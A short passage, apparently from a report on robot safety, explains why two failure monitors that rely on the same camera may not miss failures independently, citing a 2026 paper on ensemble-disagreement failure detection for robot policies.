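Assuming that the two monitors miss failures independently is also optimistic, because both may rely on the same sensors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects failures without any failure data by measuring how much several trained copies of a policy disagree. If the camera barely registers the black cable, the copies may all agree, and a monitor trained on noisy runs from the same camera would miss the trip too.
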